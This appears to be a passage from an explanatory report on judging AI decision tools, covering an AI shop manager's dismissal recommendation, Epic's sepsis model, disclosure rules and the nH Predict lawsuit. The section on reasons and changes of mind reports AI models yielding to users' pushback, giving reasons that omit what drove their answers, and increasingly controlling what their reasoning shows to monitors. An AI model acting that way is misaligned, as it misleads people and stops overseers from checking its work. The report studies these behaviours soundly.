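It is unclear what warnings the worker received, and from whom. The Next Web reports that Luna issued progressive warnings for months and arranged extra training, but Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, writes that it issued none. According to TechFeed, an earlier Andon Labs report counted 27 unexcused late arrivals at the shop and a Stockholm café, and neither location's AI agent had given a warning. Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, describes offline conversations between the worker and a human manager. Perhaps people gave the formal warnings and Luna sent only informal reminders.

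Luna may have undermined the case for dismissal. According to 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a Chinese news report, Luna once told the worker not to worry too much about being late.

Sources also disagree about how far the recommendation was Luna's own. Staff asked Luna to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", which hints at the answer. The Star reports that this request came straight after the memory search, while Corbeels reports that it came after Luna had proposed a warning. Barmann thinks people led Luna to the decision and calls the shop a marketing tool. Andon Labs announced the dismissal as the first known by an AI boss, but acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act. A co-worker confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires (2026) and called the former colleague unreliable. Most of the other details come from Andon Labs, which benefits from the publicity.

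Reports disagree on which model Luna ran on. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. By December, a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed Luna running on Claude Fable 5.2. If Luna were asked to explain the dismissal now, the answer would come from a different model from the one that recommended it.

### Reasons and changes of mind

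Luna may have moved from a warning to dismissal for a good reason. If the worker had already received written warnings, the handbook allowed the next step. But Luna may also have been responding to cues about what staff wanted to hear. The conversation alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Andon Labs could test them by giving the model the same facts, first with a neutral question and then with one that hints at keeping the worker.

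Language models often change their answers when users disagree. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had given to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers 58% of the time, going from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. A manager who argues until the model agrees therefore learns little about who was right.

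The reasons a model gives may also leave out what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Similarly, Luna could have listed lateness and the company card as its reasons even if the question about "the right fit" had changed its recommendation.

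Newer models may be harder to check in this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A short explanation beside a recommendation may therefore be a summary written for the reader rather than a record of how the model reached it.

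In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

### Asking, reading probabilities and repeating

A dismissal needs a high degree of confidence. Suppose that keeping the worker for another week while someone checks the facts costs the shop $500, and a wrongful dismissal costs $19,500 in lost wages and legal claims. By the cost rule for overrides, the manager should hold off if the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds

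500 / (500 + 19,500) = 2.5%.

So even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95% would not justify dismissing the worker today.

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Phan, Gatti and colleagues did this in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions. GPT-4o answered about 3% of them correctly, and its stated confidence was typically off by about 89 percentage points. On the benchmark's later leaderboard, GPT-5 answered about 25% correctly, and its confidence was typically off by about 50 points. The test exaggerates the problem because its creators kept questions that leading models had failed, but a manager also tends to ask for a confidence figure on hard cases.

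The second method uses the probability that a language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On short questions with fixed answers, these probabilities can help show whether an answer is right. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, which included GPT-4o, the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people could by reading its explanations.

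Token probabilities are harder to interpret for a staffing decision. If the model gives "dismiss" 35%, "terminate" 30% and "let go" 25%, each figure on its own suggests doubt, but the three add up to 90% for the same recommendation. A model that has written three paragraphs in favour of dismissal may also give "dismiss" a probability near 100% only because any other word would contradict those paragraphs. Many vendors do not show customers these probabilities.

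The third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. It needs no access to the model's workings. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal three times with each of seven models. TechFeed reports that four models recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. According to The Star, the lab concluded that the most advanced models would have agreed with Luna and weaker ones would have hesitated more.

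Three runs are too few to show that a model is consistent. A model with a 70% chance of recommending dismissal on each run would still recommend it in all three runs about 34% of the time (0.7³). More runs would solve this problem, but they would not remove the effect of a leading question included in every run.

### Ten identical answers with one mistake

Suppose Luna moves a worker's start time from 10:00 to 11:00 by email, but the attendance log keeps the old time. The worker arrives at 11:00 for several weeks, and the log shows them as an hour late each day. A manager asks the model ten times whether the worker broke the attendance rule. The output is yes every time, because the model uses the same faulty log.

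If each run were wrong 20% of the time and the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong in only about one in ten million cases (0.2¹⁰). But if the log is misleading in 5% of cases, all ten runs will be wrong together about 5% of the time. Asking a hundred times would not lower that figure, which is twice the 2.5% that would justify holding off on a dismissal.

A record of this kind could easily go wrong at Andon Market. The Next Web reports that Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

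The models agreed more widely when choosing a replacement worker. Barmann reports that the candidate had missed the original interview and was possibly underqualified. TechFeed reports that all 21 replays, across all the models, recommended hiring this person. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed worker's conduct, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as did 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one reference and did not hire the candidate. Nobody knows whether the candidate would have been a bad employee, but the replays' unanimous first recommendation left out the obvious step of checking references.

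Using a different model helps less than it might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The faulty attendance log would also mislead any model, however it was trained.

### Choosing which advice to follow

A manager whose adviser produces plausible suggestions on any subject must work out which ones suit the business. In a 2023 field experiment in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested how well small-business owners do this. They gave randomly chosen owners access over WhatsApp to an assistant that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

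The assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well beforehand improved by just over 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Owners in the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

Suppose the assistant gives two shopkeepers the same three options: cut prices, advertise or buy a generator. One knows that power cuts close the shop every Friday and therefore buys the generator. The other cuts prices, although customers had not complained about them, and loses margin on every sale. Only the first shopkeeper has used private information to choose from the advice.

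GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026, and a better model might offer fewer bad options or ask about power cuts first. The estimates for each group are also less certain than the difference between the groups. Still, the experiment measured what happened to real businesses, which a test of the model's answers cannot do.

### Checking the records

A model can produce fluent arguments for a wrong recommendation and drop a right one when challenged, so a manager who disagrees should spend little time debating it. The manager would do better to ask which facts the recommendation depends on and where each came from, then look them up without the model's help. For the dismissal at Andon Market, that would mean checking at least five claims.

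| Claim | Record to check | What would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts | The rota the worker received, and door or camera times | A changed start time that never reached the log |
| The lateness was unexcused | Messages between Luna and the worker | A message telling the worker not to worry |
| The worker had received written warnings | Dated copies, with proof that the worker received them | Only informal reminders or conversations |
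| The worker misused the company card | The time of the purchase and of the message withdrawing permission | A purchase made before the message |
| The shop treats all staff alike | Other employees' attendance and warnings | Equally late colleagues who faced no action |

The manager should also ask the worker, who may know about a changed shift or a private agreement that isn't in these records.

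Records can also reveal recommendations that the system should have made but didn't. Goryachev proposes a regular report of every policy that an agent has not enforced over a given period. Comparing the number of late arrivals with the number of formal warnings would have alerted someone to the problem at Andon Market after the third late shift, without relying on Luna to apply the handbook.

The manager should first look for dated copies of any written warnings, because the case for dismissal depends heavily on whether the worker had received one, and Luna learned of them from a member of staff during the conversation. If there are no copies, the handbook's next step is a written warning, which is close to what Luna first proposed. The exact number of late arrivals matters less, because the count could be off by several and the worker would still have broken the handbook's rule.

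## A hospital sepsis alert and what vendors should disclose about errors

Checking one recommendation, such as a dismissal, may take only a few records. Measuring how often a system is wrong takes many cases with known outcomes, which the vendor usually has before any buyer does. Epic Systems gave American hospitals that used its Epic Sepsis Model an accuracy figure, but in 2021 researchers at one of those hospitals published a much lower figure.

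Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and doctors often cannot be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic, which released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when a score passes a threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. But the model was proprietary, and researchers worried that outsiders could see little of it.

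Epic's information sheet for its sepsis model reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would achieve 50%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 63%.

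### Seven false alerts in every eight

An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a nurse who receives an alert needs to know how likely this patient is to have sepsis. The study's results give approximate counts of true and false alerts, which are enough to estimate that. McKnight's Senior Living reports that 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and left 83% of other stays unflagged (its specificity).

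| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 842 | 6,104 | 6,946 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,799 | 31,509 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 842 of the 6,946 alerts (12%) were true. The rest were false alerts, raised for patients who did not have sepsis.

Most alerts were false because the hospital had about 14 stays without sepsis for each stay with it, and 17% of a large group outnumbers 33% of a small one. In general, if a system flags a share s of the real cases and a share f of the others, and a share p of all cases are real, the fraction of alerts that are true is

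s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

At a hospital where only 2% of stays involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 4% of alerts true.

A low share of true alerts can be acceptable if alerts are rare. In the German breast-screening study, only about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, but radiologists saw 9 alerts per 1,000 scans. The sepsis model flagged about 180 of every 1,000 stays and still missed two-thirds of the cases. The absence of an alert was hardly reassuring either, since sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays.

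### How both figures could be right

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. The researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare (the US public health insurer for older people) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

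The timing of alerts also affected how accurate the model appeared. Epic treated sepsis as starting when a clinician responded to it, for example by ordering antibiotics, and the first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00. The order raises the model's score, which triggers an alert at 2:15. Counting that alert as a success makes the model look more useful than it is, because the doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. An inventory-forecasting tool could look better than it is in the same way, if it "predicted" a shortage after a manager had placed an emergency order.

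A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether the test counts hospital stays or individual scores. A patient who stays for a week and gets a score every 15 minutes has 672 scores. A per-stay test checks whether the model flagged the patient at any point before sepsis began, while a per-score test checks whether sepsis followed each score within a set period, such as four hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied both tests to a newer version of Epic's model. At the University of Michigan, the AUC was 82% per stay and 75% per score. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis, but only about one in 69 scores above the threshold was followed by sepsis within four hours. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 82% figure to a hospital where sepsis would rarely develop soon after a high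 score.

### What Epic changed

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, addresses the earlier criticisms of the method and lets each hospital adjust it using data from its own past patients. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To compare the systems, they used the threshold at which each one's model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

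| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged encounters that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 92% | 35 | 20% |

This time the researchers' results supported the vendor's figure, an AUC of 83% to 86% that Epic had reported from three sites of its own. The new version beat the old one at all four health systems, where the old one's AUC ranged from 65% to 84%. The new version did almost as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

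None of the four hospitals could have predicted from Epic's average how well the alert would work for its own staff. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because fewer of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds did not transfer either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital, so it would work better in hospitals with many emergency cases and fewer complex ones.

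Epic also disclosed that during a patient's first hour, the model's scores vary too much to be useful if no blood count is available yet. It recommends discarding these scores. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all patients with sepsis. A hospital that has seen only the AUC may assume that the model covers everyone. If it knows about this gap, it can have a nurse screen new arrivals or speed up its blood tests.

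Every site in the study had adjusted the model first, so the results do not apply to an unadjusted version. The alerts were live, so they could have led doctors to order the tests and treatment that the study used to identify sepsis, although sepsis rates did not rise. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2026 results should not reassure managers at organisations using the first version.

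### A US label for predictive tools, and its removal

In 2024, a US rule known as HTI-1 made it easier for hospitals to get such details. ONC (2024), the office in the US health department that runs certification of health record software, published the rule. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals use certified software. From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool as part of it had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered

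- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer had validated it and how well it performed;
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

Such a label might not have exposed the problem with Epic's first model. Epic's information sheet already contained an accuracy figure that was correct by Epic's definition. A buyer would have had to notice that the validation relied on billing codes and ask what difference that made.

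In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the label. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information, and that there was no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at it. It also said the label had not produced the expected benefits, burdened certified developers but not their competitors, and held back innovation.

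The California Department of Justice (2026) objected, citing its earlier inquiry into healthcare algorithms, which had found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally could not see how the tools worked. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of roughly 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Nonalgorithmic adds that the label's main readers were always the teams that choose and oversee a hospital's software, not bedside clinicians.

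Neither side had strong evidence. The label requirement had been in force for only about a year when ONC proposed to remove it, so the lack of published benefits proves little. But people who say in a survey that transparency is important may still never open the label, and California did not show that a label had changed any hospital's decision.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, and it kept its plan to drop the label. Developers also no longer need to show that they manage the risks of these tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

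Federal anti-discrimination rules still require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. The label helped them do this, but after December they will have to ask for that information, preferably before they sign a contract.

### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The European Union is moving towards mandatory disclosure, but slowly. Article 13 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that deployers can understand. These must include

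- the system's accuracy, the measures used to test it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people;
- where appropriate, what input data it needs, and relevant facts about the data used to train and test it;
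- changes that the provider planned in advance, and the maintenance and updates the system needs.

The instructions must also describe human oversight measures. For Epic's second model, the missing blood count would be a foreseeable circumstance that affects accuracy. The information on performance by group would include the 2026 study's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, which showed no major differences beyond those that sepsis rates explained.

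Article 13 does not specify which measure of accuracy to use, so a provider could probably report an AUC per stay and leave out the share of alerts that are true. The phrase "where appropriate" is also open to interpretation. Technical standards should settle some of these questions, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites that delay as a reason for giving providers more time.

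The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the new regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Software that recommends dismissing a worker or rejecting a personal loan would therefore normally come under Article 13. Many tools that set jacket prices or order bottled water would fall outside it because the Act does not list these uses as high-risk, so their buyers get whatever disclosure they negotiate.

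### A claimed error rate below one in 100,000

General consumer law still limits what a vendor can claim. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' records and drafted clinical notes, and at least four Texas hospitals used its products. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is incorrect or misleading output. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and could have deceived hospitals.

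The two sides settled in September 2024 under a five-year agreement. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces agreed either to disclose clearly what its measures mean or to have an independent auditor substantiate them. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate, so the settlement does not establish that the figure was false.

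A hospital can still ask what it would take to support such a claim. Suppose a vendor checks n notes and finds no severe errors. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

With 10,000 notes, the chance of a clean result is about 90%, so a clean result is weak evidence that the true rate is lower. The vendor would need about 300,000 notes to reduce that chance to 5%, and someone would have to compare each note with the patient's record.

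The definition of a severe error matters as much as the sample. One reviewer might call a wrong dose severe only if it could kill the patient, while another would count any wrong dose. The error rate also depends on the unit. If each note has 50 sentences, one error per 100,000 sentences is one per 2,000 notes.

Some vendors disclaim accuracy, as the supplier of Rite Aid's face-matching software did. Buyers then can't complain that an accuracy figure was false, but they also don't have one to use.

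### A disclosure sheet for a stock-forecasting tool

Suppose a grocery chain is buying a tool that forecasts weekly demand for each product in each store. The vendor advertises that 81% of its forecasts are within 20% of actual demand. A buyer should ask for that figure broken down by situation and by whether the forecast was too high or too low. The invented figures below are consistent with the advertisement.

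| Situation | Share of forecasts | Too low by more than 20% | Too high by more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established product, ordinary week | 85% | 6% | 8% |
| Promotion | 8% | 30% | 12% |
| Product on sale for less than 13 weeks | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Local event missing from the tool's data | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| All forecasts | 100% | 10% | 9% |

For the bottled water in the earlier example, a manager should order extra when the forecast is more than 10% likely to be too low. The overall rate is also about 10%, so it doesn't help the manager decide. The breakdown is more useful because it supports following the tool in ordinary weeks and ordering extra during promotions. For sandwiches, where the threshold was 90%, none of these rates would justify a larger order.

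The rest of the sheet would record what the buyer needs to interpret these rates and keep them up to date.

| Item | Example entry | How the buyer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an error | Compares forecasts with sales and leaves out weeks when the product sold out | See that the test omits the worst shortages, and ask for an estimate that includes them |
| Data used | Sales, prices, planned promotions, weather and public holidays. No local events or competitors' prices | Tell managers what they may know that the tool does not |
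| Known failure conditions | Stock counts more than seven days old; discounts deeper than any in the training data | Send these cases to a person |
| Test dates and sites | January to June 2026, in 40 suburban supermarkets whose data the vendor did not use for training | Judge whether the results apply to small city shops at Christmas |
| Version changes | Version 3.2, September 2026: low forecasts during promotions fell from 34% to 30%, and those for new products rose from 21% to 25% | Decide whether and when to switch |
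| Incident notices | The vendor tells all customers within two working days of finding a fault, and lists the affected dates and products | Correct orders before delivery |
| Right to test | The buyer can run the tool without acting on it for eight weeks, repeat this after major updates, and keep and share the results | Check the vendor's rates in its own stores |
| Payment | A flat fee, with no money from the chain's suppliers | Look for reasons why the tool might favour larger orders |

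The entry on version changes has to show gains and losses separately because an update can improve forecasts on average while making them worse for some products. A chain that launches many new products might prefer to stay on the old version for a while, if the contract allows it. Nonalgorithmic similarly recommends that hospitals write the 31 source attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every update.

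The payment entry is similar to a requirement in HTI-1, which required developers to disclose who had funded a tool. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatment and earn part of the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A buyer who knew the payment terms would have had good reason to check the denials first, though these figures do not prove that the terms caused the errors.

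During the test period, the chain should save each forecast before it knows the result. It should also record when managers placed emergency orders, so that it does not credit the tool with predicting shortages that staff had already noticed.

### Vendors' objections

Most of the sheet would not reveal a vendor's methods, which the vendor may consider trade secrets. The Michigan researchers measured the accuracy of Epic's model using its scores and the patients' outcomes, and a competitor could not rebuild the model from the result. The list of inputs is more sensitive because it might reveal a valuable source of data the vendor has found, such as card spending near each store. The vendor could name the general type of data instead, or disclose the list under a confidentiality agreement. A manager would still learn whether the tool used data about the street festival.

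Vendors, especially small ones, can fairly object to the cost of disclosure, but a company that has tested its tool should already have most of the error rates and can calculate the breakdown from the same saved forecasts. ONC's estimate that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion is a poor guide to the cost of disclosure, because it covers all the criteria the rule removes or revises, not only the label. If a vendor does not publish its tool's failure conditions, some of the cost also moves to buyers, because each customer has to discover those conditions separately.

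ONC's complaint that busy staff do not read labels also applies to shops. A store manager with an order due at noon will not read a sheet of error rates. The chain's buyers and analysts can read the full sheet, and the ordering screen can show the manager only the line that applies, such as "Promotion: 3 in 10 forecasts are too low."

The objection that results vary by site is harder to answer. The share of true alerts from the same sepsis model ranged from 13% to 26% across four health systems, so a vendor cannot guarantee one error rate for every customer. In retail, accuracy also depends on things the buyer controls, such as how carefully staff count stock. A contract could instead require the vendor to report the range across its customers, explain what is typical of the best and worst sites, and help each buyer run its own test.

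Such a test is more precise when it includes more cases. Suppose the vendor's sheet lists 30% of forecasts during promotions as too low. With 200 promotion forecasts, a chain could estimate its own rate to within about 6 percentage points. With 20, the margin would be about 20 points, too wide to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 15%. A single shop might need more than a year to collect enough promotions, and the vendor could have replaced the version by then. Small buyers would do better to pool their results, so they should refuse any contract term that stops them from sharing them.

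## The nH Predict care forecast: whether staff were free to disagree

Employees who risk their jobs by departing from a forecast gain little from knowing how often it is wrong. Former employees of naviHealth, part of UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, say they faced this risk with nH Predict, which forecasts how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet decided who is right.

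nH Predict forecasts care for patients in Medicare Advantage, private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits. After a stroke or a broken hip, many of these patients move from hospital to a nursing home for daily nursing or therapy. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023, in articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. They report that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how much therapy the patient will need, when they can leave and what help they will need afterwards.

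nH Predict bases its forecast on how long similar patients stayed. Medicare coverage depends instead on whether this patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only a nursing home can provide. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The forecast was 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying shortly after that, when staff still needed a hoist to move her. She lost two appeals and ran up a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that she was entitled to the care and that the insurer should pay in full. The judge did not find that the forecast had caused the denial.

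### Who can end coverage

In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn statements filed with it, the company describes how a nursing-home stay comes up for review:

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses nH Predict to help choose a review date.
2. By that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director.
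3. The medical director, a physician, decides whether to end coverage.

Coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. According to UnitedHealth, they use their own clinical judgement to set review dates, and physicians apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool.

Some records suggest that the forecast reached physicians. Ross and Herman obtained a file in which a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast of 16.6 days when arguing that an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder no longer qualified for care. That was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and her insurer was another company. UnitedHealth also acknowledges that until May 2023, staff who reviewed requests for admission ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request to a medical director. It maintains that the directors never relied on these reports to deny care. But a physician who reads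 the forecast before examining the file may find it hard to disregard.

The coordinators' freedom matters even if a physician makes every denial, because coordinators can approve another week of care without involving the physician. If they are afraid to approve it, the case goes to the physician. According to Ross and Herman, coordinators complained internally in 2021 that physicians were also rejecting their recommendations to continue care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager at naviHealth said the company did not know of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

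### A margin of one day in a hundred

Ross and Herman obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth set coordinators a 2022 target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast. It narrowed the margin to 1% for 2023. The target applied to all of a coordinator's patients together, so if the tool forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them under the 2023 target.

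Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals that included this target, though she had also missed paperwork deadlines. The company described the target as one of several measures. A spokesperson said that if a coordinator missed it, supervisors would look into why, and that they would not apply it to an individual patient's care.

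The change from 3% to 1% may have been smaller than it looks, because the 2023 figure included short stays, which the 2022 document did not mention. A patient with a 17-day forecast who went back to hospital after five days would have given the coordinator 12 days to use for other patients. This would have improved the coordinator's measured performance even though the patient had got worse.

Even with a good forecast, many coordinators would miss such a target by chance. Suppose a coordinator has 27 patients with an average forecast of 17 days, or 459 days in total. The 1% margin is then less than five days across all 27 patients. Suppose also that the forecasts are right on average, that each patient's need varies independently around the forecast with a standard deviation of 8 days, and that every patient stays exactly as long as necessary. The standard deviation of the total is then 8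 × √27, or about 42 days, and the coordinator will exceed the 1% margin about 46% of the time and a 3% margin about 37% of the time.

A target like this also makes the tool's accuracy hard to check. If payment stops on day 17 because the forecast was 17 days, many patients will leave on about that day, and the forecast will look accurate. Older records have a similar flaw because some past patients left when they could not afford to stay, as Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman. At the time of the investigation, naviHealth had published no study of how well the tool performed in practice.

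### The lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family paid for his care after UnitedHealthcare stopped covering it, and his estate sued the company in November 2023. Other patients and their families have joined the case, and they want to bring it on behalf of everyone whose benefits UnitedHealthcare denied because of nH Predict.

| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's position |
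|---|---|---|
| Who decides when coverage ends? | nH Predict, in place of physicians | Physicians, using Medicare's criteria |
| Can staff depart from the forecast? | Only under threat of dismissal | Denies the threat; coordinators use clinical judgement |
| How often are denials wrong? | Appeals reverse more than 90% of them | Denies the claim; the figure appears to cover other insurers too |
| What follows a successful appeal? | Another denial, until the patient gives up | Denies this |

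The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, rest on the company's own insurance documents, which promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process, since the alleged cycle of repeated denials would make it futile. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the cycle exists.

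In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth had argued that the coordinators' records were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. The company must also produce its internal AI review board's documents about nH Predict. It does not have to produce the tool's source code, data or rules, which the court did not consider relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to show whether staff were free to disagree with the tool, even without seeing how it works.

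The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It cited a US Senate report as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This does not show that the tool caused the increase, because naviHealth's staff took over the reviews at the same time. UnitedHealth also points out that the Senate investigation covered several other tools.

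The latest ruling was on a procedural point. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The company wanted to add the filed-rate defence, under which courts will not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. It responds to the argument, repeated in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because of how the company used nH Predict. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group repeated its denials in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action.

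### Why 90% is not the error rate

People on social media have turned the first allegation about appeals into a claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 0.2% of them, and 90% of those appeals succeed. Then 180 of the 200 appealed denials were wrong, and nobody has reviewed the other 99,800. The error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unreviewed denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, because patients who appeal differ from those who don't. They may have stronger cases, or a relative with time to make the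 calls.

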